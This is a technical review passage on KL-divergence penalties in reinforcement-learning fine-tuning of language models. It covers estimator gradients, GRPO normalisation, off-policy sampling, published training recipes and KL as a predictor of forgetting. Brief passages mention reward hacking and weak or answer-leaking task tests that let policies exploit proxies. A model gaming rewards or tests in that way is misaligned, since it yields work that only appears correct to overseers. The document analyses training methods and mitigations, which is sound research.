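With other rewards, the optimum falls below the frontier, but possibly not by much. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a k3 loss at β = 1.05 leads to an expected reward of 1.33 at a divergence of 0.32 nats. The gain over the reference policy is 98 per cent of the largest possible at that divergence.

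### Effects on later tokens

A language model's response is a series of choices, and most code applies the penalty to each token separately. This introduces an error even if the gradient for each token is correct. An early token affects which text follows, and therefore how much the policy will diverge from the reference later. Writing ℓ_t for the log ratio at token t, the gradient of the divergence over the whole response is:

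E_π[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_T) · ∇log π(y_t) ]

A per-token loss keeps only ℓ_t in the bracket, whereas putting the whole-response k1 estimate in the reward includes the later terms. Computing each token's KL from the full next-token distribution reduces noise, but differentiating the sum of these per-token KLs still omits the later terms.

To see what this does, suppose the reference policy begins a response with A or B, each half of the time. A always leads to a reward of 0.6. B leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to 0. At β = 0.1, the two versions of the penalty lead to these policies:

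| Penalty | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL from the reference (nats) | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 35% | 0.740 | 1.66 | 0.574 |
| Each token separately | 98% | 0.988 | 5.07 | 0.481 |

Succeeding after B requires a divergence of more than 4 nats at the next token. The per-token penalty doesn't count this divergence when the policy chooses between A and B, so the policy chooses B too often and moves three times as far from the reference. It is still close to the frontier, where the expected reward at 5.07 nats is 0.990. As with k3, the main effect is that β no longer sets the intended trade-off between reward and divergence.

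*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restores the missing terms by subtracting β times the sum of the current and later log ratios from each token's advantage. In the paper's main large-model experiment on mathematical reasoning, this raised pass@16, kept entropy higher and reduced drift compared with the usual per-token losses.

### Why GRPO cannot simply move the penalty into the reward

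GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group, which can cancel β when the KL estimate is part of the reward. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct and their log ratios are 5, 6, 7 and 8 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalised rewards are 0.995, 0.994, 0.993 and 0.992. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A β of 1 would give the same advantages. On prompts where every response is correct, or every response is wrong, the penalty alone therefore determines the advantages, and their size is the same for any positive β.

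Yao and colleagues show that the distortion is general. With a 0/1 reward and large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2·arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. Subtracting the penalty before this division changes the objective, so they apply it after computing the advantages.

Their formula also implies that GRPO's effective penalty coefficient varies by prompt, even when the KL term is separate. The slope of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the effective coefficient is β · √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5β when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1β when it succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Achieving the highest average reward at a given average divergence requires the same coefficient on every prompt, so GRPO can fall short of that reward even if its KL gradient is correct.

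### What the errors do in practice

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a policy with 100 possible outcomes, using four samples per gradient. When they minimised only the divergence, putting k1 in the loss made the divergence rise, because noise moved the policy at random. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the correct gradient brought the policy closer to the tilted distribution as the number of samples grew. With k3 in the loss, the policy settled at the different optimum that the theory predicts.

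Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the correct answer. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given divergence, as expected when the penalty has no effect. Putting k3 in the loss gave a reward–KL curve similar to that of the correct gradient. They suggest that these runs stayed close enough to the reference policy for the two directions of KL to be nearly equal. The 0/1 reward may also explain the similarity, because it allows the optimum with a k3 loss to lie on the reward–KL frontier at any distance from the reference.

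The choice mattered much more in a distillation experiment, where the 8-billion-parameter model learned to imitate a 70-billion-parameter reference model by minimising KL(π‖π_ref). Among per-token losses, the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 barely reduced it. Including the effects on later tokens reduced it faster, especially with a method to reduce noise. This shows that the errors can be serious when the policy is far from the reference, but distillation has no separate reward, so the experiment does not measure a reward–KL trade-off.

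A larger comparison is in Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH with RLOO, a batch size of 256 and β between 0.05 and 1. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss:

| Estimate | Position | Correct gradient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable at some β |
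| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the two-outcome calculation, in which the penalty pushed the policy away from the reference.

Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvements over k3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics tests | Physics, chemistry and biology tests |
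|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A shorter experiment with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1 used the same estimate in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient. With either k1 or k3 as the estimate, this performed better than k3 in the loss alone. Since both estimates did better, the result is good evidence that the gradient matters and that k1 has no special advantage.

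The evidence about efficiency is weaker, because Shah and colleagues compared accuracy at equal β, not at equal divergence. A k3 loss can act like a stronger penalty at the same β, and in these experiments a smaller β gave higher accuracy with both methods. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward could therefore come from the policy moving further from the reference. Their measurements don't settle this. The policy trained with k3 in the loss had a lower KL(π_ref‖π), but a k3 loss penalises that divergence, so the result doesn't establish which policy had the lower KL(π‖π_ref). In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without any KL penalty performed best.

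### Responses from an earlier policy

GRPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch, so after the first step the responses come from an earlier policy, π_old. Its reward term corrects for this with the ratio w = π/π_old for each token. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO's KL term lacks this correction. Suppose the two-outcome policy gave one outcome a probability of 0.8 when it generated the batch and now gives it 0.9. The intended gradient is 0.20, but the k3 loss gives an average of 0.76, because the other outcome is overrepresented in the batch relative to the current policy.

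Their correction is to multiply k3 by w and differentiate the product:

∇(w · k3) = w · k3 · ∇log π + w · (1 − ρ) · ∇log π = w · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π

The average of this over samples from the old policy is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref), which is 0.20 in the example. The weight also corrects the gradient on the first step, when w equals 1. The estimate is unchanged there, but the gradient of the weight supplies the missing term. The correction applies to each token separately, so it still leaves out the effects on later tokens. It also does not adjust for the preceding text having come from the old policy.

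Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat the form of the penalty as a design choice. Zhang and colleagues note that the average of k3 is the unnormalised KL divergence, which also applies to functions that do not sum to 1. A language model's probabilities do sum to 1, so in that case the unnormalised KL divergence equals the ordinary one. This explains why k3 has the correct value on average, but it does not make the uncorrected gradient of k3 correct.

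Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 mathematics problems. On the 2025 AIME competition, the best checkpoint of one corrected version reached 52.1 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for DAPO and 40.6 per cent for GRPO. On the 2024 competition it reached 57.8 per cent, compared with 57.4 per cent for DAPO and 44.0 per cent for GRPO. These runs do not isolate the effect of the KL correction, because the new method also used a wider clipping range than GRPO, filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one.

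### When the sampler and the trainer differ

Large training systems often generate responses on different machines from the ones that update the model. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) calls the model that generates responses the sampler and the one being updated the trainer. The sampler may be several updates behind the trainer. Even when their parameters are identical, the sampler can give slightly different probabilities from the trainer because generation software uses different numerical methods and sampling settings.

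An exact correction would weight each response by the product of its token ratios, but that product becomes extremely noisy for long responses. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. A batch of 512 responses of 1,000 tokens then provides about as much information as 42 responses from the trainer. With 4,000 tokens per response, the batch provides less information than one such response.

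Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, showed that a KL penalty can help avoid this. They studied updates that multiply each response's log-probability gradient by a weight and an advantage. Such an update leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if it uses the full product of ratios, or if it combines a KL penalty in the reward with a suitable baseline. This baseline is the average penalised reward of the sampler's responses to the prompt.

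With the KL penalty, all responses have the same penalised reward at the optimum, so every advantage is zero there, whichever policy generated the responses. Without the penalty, good and bad responses still have different advantages at the optimum, so training on another policy's responses can push the policy away from the optimum. Cao and colleagues prove a regret bound for this method, but it requires the sampler's data to cover every policy that training could choose. Shifting the baseline by a constant relaxes this requirement to covering one good policy.

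Shah and colleagues tested the penalty with a lagging sampler. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Higher levels allow older samples. Training was unstable when they used no penalty, put k1 in the loss, or put k3 in the reward. It was stable when they put k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better final results on MATH. None of these versions has the exact gradient when the sampler lags, so the experiments show that a penalty can stabilise such training, but they don't show that the gradient must be exact.

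### Fitting the log ratio by regression

Zhang's method, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), replaces the policy gradient with a regression. It uses the sampler, μ, as the reference policy for each update, so the target is μ reweighted by exp(r/β). Taking logarithms gives a condition that the target satisfies for every response:

β · log [π(y)/μ(y)] = r(y) − c

The constant c is the same for all responses to a prompt. KLPO adjusts the trainer to minimise the squared difference between the two sides over the sampler's responses. For example, if the sampler gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, then the two log ratios must differ by 1, so the better response must have a probability of 73 per cent.

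Importance weights are unnecessary because the condition holds for every response and the target does not depend on how often each one appears, provided that the sampler can produce them all. The sampler's probability enters only through a logarithm. A ratio of 20,000 would dominate a weighted average, but its natural logarithm is about 10.

The constant c is hard to find because it depends on the rewards of all possible responses to the prompt. Zhang's main version avoids this by applying the regression to each token, with the sampler's advantage as the reward. The best-fitting constant is then β · KL(μ‖π) at that position, which the code can compute from the two next-token distributions. Zhang proves that the final reward can replace the advantage without changing the average gradient, if the code takes each token's log-probability gradient and subtracts the average of that gradient over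 the sampler's next-token distribution. KLPO therefore needs only one response per prompt and no value function. To save memory, the code can estimate the averages from a few extra sampled tokens at each position.

KLPO does not by itself limit divergence from the original model, because its reference changes during training. If every update applied to whole responses and reached its target exactly, n updates would multiply the original probabilities by exp(n · r/β). The policy would stay on the frontier, but its effective penalty coefficient would fall to β/n.

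The token-level version can also leave the frontier, because it scores each token by how well the sampler would do after it. In the example with A and B, the sampler succeeds only 1 per cent of the time after B. Starting from the reference policy with β = 0.1, the first target gives B a probability of 0.3 per cent, while the tilted distribution gives it 35 per cent.

Zhang supports KLPO with proofs and leaves large-scale experiments to future work. The theorems concern average gradients and exact fits, so they do not show how noisy training would be with one long response per prompt.

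### How much of the gap these errors explain

Errors in the KL term probably explain only a small part of the gap between policy-gradient training and the frontier, because some of the clearest shortfalls occurred without them. Ziegler and colleagues put k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, but their PPO runs were still well below the frontier until they trained for longer. Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty, so a wrongly differentiated penalty cannot explain their high divergence.

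The most damaging errors are using k1 in the loss and using k3 in the reward. Using k1 in the loss leaves training without an effective KL penalty to help correct inefficient steps, and that correction made a large difference in the earlier two-parameter example. Using k3 in the reward can make training collapse, which developers are likely to notice.

Using the more common k3 loss and omitting effects on later tokens mainly change how far the policy moves at a given β. This makes β misleading and comparisons at equal β unfair, but the worked examples suggest that the resulting policies can still be close to the frontier. The whole KL term also has little influence at the small β that many reasoning runs use. With β = 0.001, a divergence of 10 nats lowers the objective by only 0.01, and doubling the penalty by mistake lowers it by only another 0.01.

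The only direct evidence is the MATH experiment by Tang and Munos, in which k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar reward–KL curves. Those runs stayed close to the reference policy. The distillation results suggest that the errors could matter more in long runs that move far from it, especially with rewards that take many values.

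## Published training practice: keeping, changing or dropping the penalty

At the small β that many developers use, errors in the KL term hardly matter, and several developers have removed the term. Preference training usually keeps the penalty. For training with verifiable rewards, the recipes published in 2025 and 2026 range from keeping the penalty throughout to omitting it, and the newest recipes limit how far the model drifts from the policy that generated the data instead of from the original model.

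### Preference training

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near a target. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, developers have since returned to a small fixed β. Hugging Face has deleted the adaptive controller from its training library, TRL, and the Allen Institute for AI's training code, open-instruct, has a fixed β of 0.05.

A fixed β sets the weight of the divergence penalty but doesn't determine how far the policy diverges. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.05, the tilted distribution would have an expected reward 20 standard deviations above the reference policy's, at a divergence of 200 nats. Real responses almost never score that highly, so the final reward and divergence depend as much on the length of training and the best available responses as on β.

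Some released models use other methods for preference training. In an overview of models and their training methods, Zhang and colleagues list DPO for Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 4, and improved versions of BOND, WARP and WARM for Google's Gemma 3. WARM averages the weights of reward models, as WARP does for policies. Gemma 3 shows that imitating best-of-N with BOND and averaging weights can work in a widely used model. It is weaker evidence that these methods beat a well-tuned policy gradient, because Google researchers developed all three and the overview does not compare them with alternatives.

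### Dropping the penalty for verifiable rewards

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a system that trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems without a KL penalty. *DAPO* argues briefly that the penalty is unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns long chains of reasoning. This is a good reason to expect a strong penalty to interfere with training, but it does not show that all of the movement is useful.

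*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning applied directly to pretrained models, gives three other reasons:

- A reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, but a rule that checks the final answer works anywhere.
- Training no longer needs the memory and computation for a reference model. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a frozen copy at two bytes per parameter takes 64 GB.
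- Performance may improve. The paper cites earlier work for this and sets β to zero throughout, so it contains no test of its own.

The first reason is the strongest, but it depends on the quality of the check. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with an automatic test for each task. A language model reviewed 14,601 of these tests and judged that 76.4 per cent were too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 per cent leaked the answer. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent. A verifiable reward can therefore still be a poor proxy. Even with a perfect check, the other reasons for staying near the reference still apply, such as keeping variety and abilities that the reward does not measure.

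Direct tests of the penalty are scarce. *DAPO* reports a rise from 30 to 50 per cent on AIME 2024 as its techniques accumulate, but removing the penalty is not one of the steps. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long responses, follows *DAPO* in leaving the penalty out. The available comparisons point in different directions:

- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports only small differences in performance with and without the penalty, for three versions of GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model.
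- The *Tmax* researchers found that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward. They gave no figures and chose β = 0.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026) describes training a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy levelled off. With β at 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer.

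The *ReToolSQL* result suggests that a penalty can be most useful early in training, before the policy has settled on a few kinds of response. However, the comparison is between a penalty schedule and training without a penalty, so it does not show that removing the penalty later was better than keeping it.

In the theorem-proving experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, the benefit of a penalty appeared only over many attempts, so developers who judge a training method by single-attempt accuracy may miss it.

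Dropping the penalty also changes which theoretical results apply. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, includes the identity that relates the penalised objective to the tilted distribution, but notes that the identity does not describe the recipe's own training, which has no KL term.

### Resetting the reference

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's account of unusually long training runs, disagrees with *DAPO* about the penalty. The NVIDIA researchers used DAPO's looser clipping and adjusted the sampling temperature to slow the loss of entropy, but found a KL penalty to be a stronger and more stable remedy. As training went on, the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, so the researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives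 the same explanation for why runs with a fixed reference stall after a few hundred steps.

Training on the penalised objective should stall once the policy reaches the tilted distribution, because the objective cannot be improved further. Resetting the reference allows another tilt of the same strength, so repeated resets weaken the effective penalty, as KLPO's moving reference does.

For example, take a reference policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a β of 1. Each round multiplies the odds of success by e, so the success rate rises to 23, 45 and then 69 per cent. After the third round the policy is 1.0 nats from the original model but only 0.12 nats from the latest reference. Logging only the second figure greatly understates how far the policy has moved from the original model.

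Resetting the reference may still do more than weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets, in preference training, with a schedule that keeps the original reference and uses β/i in round i. If the earlier rounds converge, both methods have the same optimum in every round. The schedule did better than a fixed β, and resets did better than both. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the policy where the reward model has already proved accurate, while a weaker penalty towards the original model lets it move elsewhere. This fits the earlier evidence that distance alone is a poor guide to where a proxy fails.

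### Limiting drift from the sampling policy

Drift between the trainer and the sampler has become a more pressing problem with agents that use tools. The *Tmax* runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Instability increased when the agent took more than ten turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. The trainer and the sampler can diverge more over longer tasks. Lambert considers drift from the sampler, rather than from the original model, the main problem in this kind of training.

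*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, describes a version of GRPO without the KL term, with the stated aim of speeding up improvement. A token contributes nothing to the update if the probability computed for it by the training software is less than half or more than twice the probability computed by the generation software.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar mask, which removes a token's policy gradient if its log ratio to the sampling policy leaves a fixed interval. The objective also subtracts τ times the squared log ratio. When the current policy is close to the sampling policy, the average squared log ratio is about twice the KL divergence, so this term acts like a KL penalty with a coefficient of 2τ, measured from the recent policy instead of a fixed reference. Moonshot uses this objective both for tasks with an automatic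 check and for general tasks scored by reward models. To limit reward hacking on the general tasks, it varies the criteria that the reward models apply.

PPO's clipping also limits how far the policy drifts from the one that generated the samples, but it acts on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it treats rare and common tokens very differently. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 gives a ratio of 2, well outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although hardly any probability has moved. A fall from 0.95 to 0.80 moves 15 percentage points but stays within the range. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that clipping therefore suppresses exploratory tokens and constrains common ones too little.

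In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the ratio with an estimate of the divergence between the two next-token distributions. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If this exceeds a threshold, the code blocks updates that would increase the change but allows those that would reduce it. With the threshold of 0.1 from *Tmax*, the rare token's probability could keep rising, but the common token's could not keep falling. Qi and colleagues found this method more efficient and stable than their GRPO baselines.

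Like PPO's clipping, these limits do not restrict the total distance from the original model, but an unpenalised run does not necessarily keep moving further away. Lambert shows a run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0 in which the reward climbed over about a million responses, while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated.

### How much can be inferred from these recipes

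The published coefficients vary widely:

| Recipe or code | Used for | Penalty on divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| open-instruct | General post-training | 0.05 |
| *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) | Training during an attempt at a problem | 0.1 in almost all cases |
| *ReToolSQL* | Database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |
| *DAPO* | Mathematics | None |
| *GLM-5* | Mathematics, science, code and tool use | None |
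| *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Reasoning, agents and general tasks | None |
| *Tmax* | Terminal tasks | None |

The non-zero values are not directly comparable, partly because the recipes average over tokens differently. The zeros are easier to interpret, but they are not four independent findings that the penalty is harmful, because developers copy one another's settings. For example, *GLM-5* uses the same clipping limits as *DAPO*, 0.2 and 0.28.

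The recipes also change many things at once. *Tmax* reports that reducing noise from the computing infrastructure could turn a run that collapsed at 300 steps into one that trained smoothly to 1,000. A penalty might therefore look valuable only on the noisier system. Published accounts also leave out important details. The *DAPO* team's first GRPO run reached 30 per cent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent from the same starting model, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's paper omitted important steps. Closed laboratories publish even less, so the record mainly reflects open-weight models.

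Developers keep a training recipe if it produces a good enough model on the benchmarks they check. They rarely have the compute to compare several penalties at full scale, and they may not notice a loss of variety or of abilities they did not test. Although current practice is good evidence that strong models do not require a reference penalty, it gives little reason to think that zero is the best value for the penalty.

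### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The case for a penalty depends partly on whether a larger KL divergence means that the model has lost more of what people want to keep. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the main evidence that it does in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

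Among dozens of models trained with different settings, those trained with GRPO learned the new task with almost no loss on the other benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. A quadratic curve in KL(reference‖new), measured on prompts from the new task, explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes comes from a much smaller experiment with a three-layer image classifier.

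That small experiment provides the best evidence about what causes forgetting. The network first learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. It then learned to label digits as odd or even by naming any digit with the same parity, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original network's answers. When they used these labels for supervised training, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. A network trained by supervised learning on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network also forgot no more than the reinforcement-learned one. In this experiment, forgetting depended more on the outputs the network learned to produce than on the training algorithm.

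In the image experiment, KL(new‖reference), which the usual penalty limits, predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights changed had an R² of 0.58 or less. This makes the usual penalty a reasonable tool for limiting forgetting, at least in that setting. But GRPO training caused little forgetting without a penalty, so the study does not show that adding one would help.

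Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the reference policy. According to the theorem, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(new‖reference) among those the model can represent. This result assumes that each update is a complete projection onto a target distribution. Sinha and colleagues calculated that ordinary gradient steps instead favour whichever correct answer is already more likely, and so move the policy away from the filtered model. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that reinforcement learning moves less than supervised training.

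*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(reference‖new) and the loss of performance on other tasks across models, methods and datasets. A straight line would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation. GRPO again produced less divergence and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

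*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests the rule that higher KL means more forgetting, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that learned new facts. On one dataset, models with a higher KL did forget more. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six models, so it must exceed about 0.8 in absolute value to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The results give reason to doubt that the rule is universal, but they are too weak to show that higher KL reduces forgetting.

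### Changes that KL barely registers

A change in response length can be obvious to users but add little to the KL divergence. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so it pushes down each token of a 4,000-token wrong answer only a quarter as hard as each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this encourages long wrong answers. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing both this division and GRPO's scaling by the standard deviation of rewards made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy.

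A KL penalty would do little to prevent such a change. In the earlier example of a policy that doubled its responses from five sentences to ten, the KL was 0.37 nats. Standard GRPO averages the penalty over tokens, and at 20 tokens per sentence this KL is less than 0.002 nats per token. With β = 0.05, the penalty for doubling the length would be less than 0.0001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

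Averaging the KL over prompts can also hide large changes on a few of them. If a policy moves 5 nats from the reference on one prompt in 1,000 and nowhere else, the average KL is 0.005 nats, even if a change on those prompts would be dangerous. The penalty covers only the prompts used in training, so the KL from a run on mathematics problems does not show whether the model has become worse at translation.

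Developers have therefore added more direct protections. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a KL penalty but also mixed in gradients from ordinary pretraining text to recover performance lost on public language benchmarks, as Lambert describes.

The GLM-5 developers, who dropped the penalty, found that training on one objective after another eroded earlier skills. They added a final stage in which checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. The model generates responses to prompts from each teacher's training set, and the advantage of each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the model's. The average of this over the model's responses is the negative of a KL divergence from the teacher. The final stage therefore brings back a KL term, but measures it from the checkpoint that had the skill each prompt calls for.
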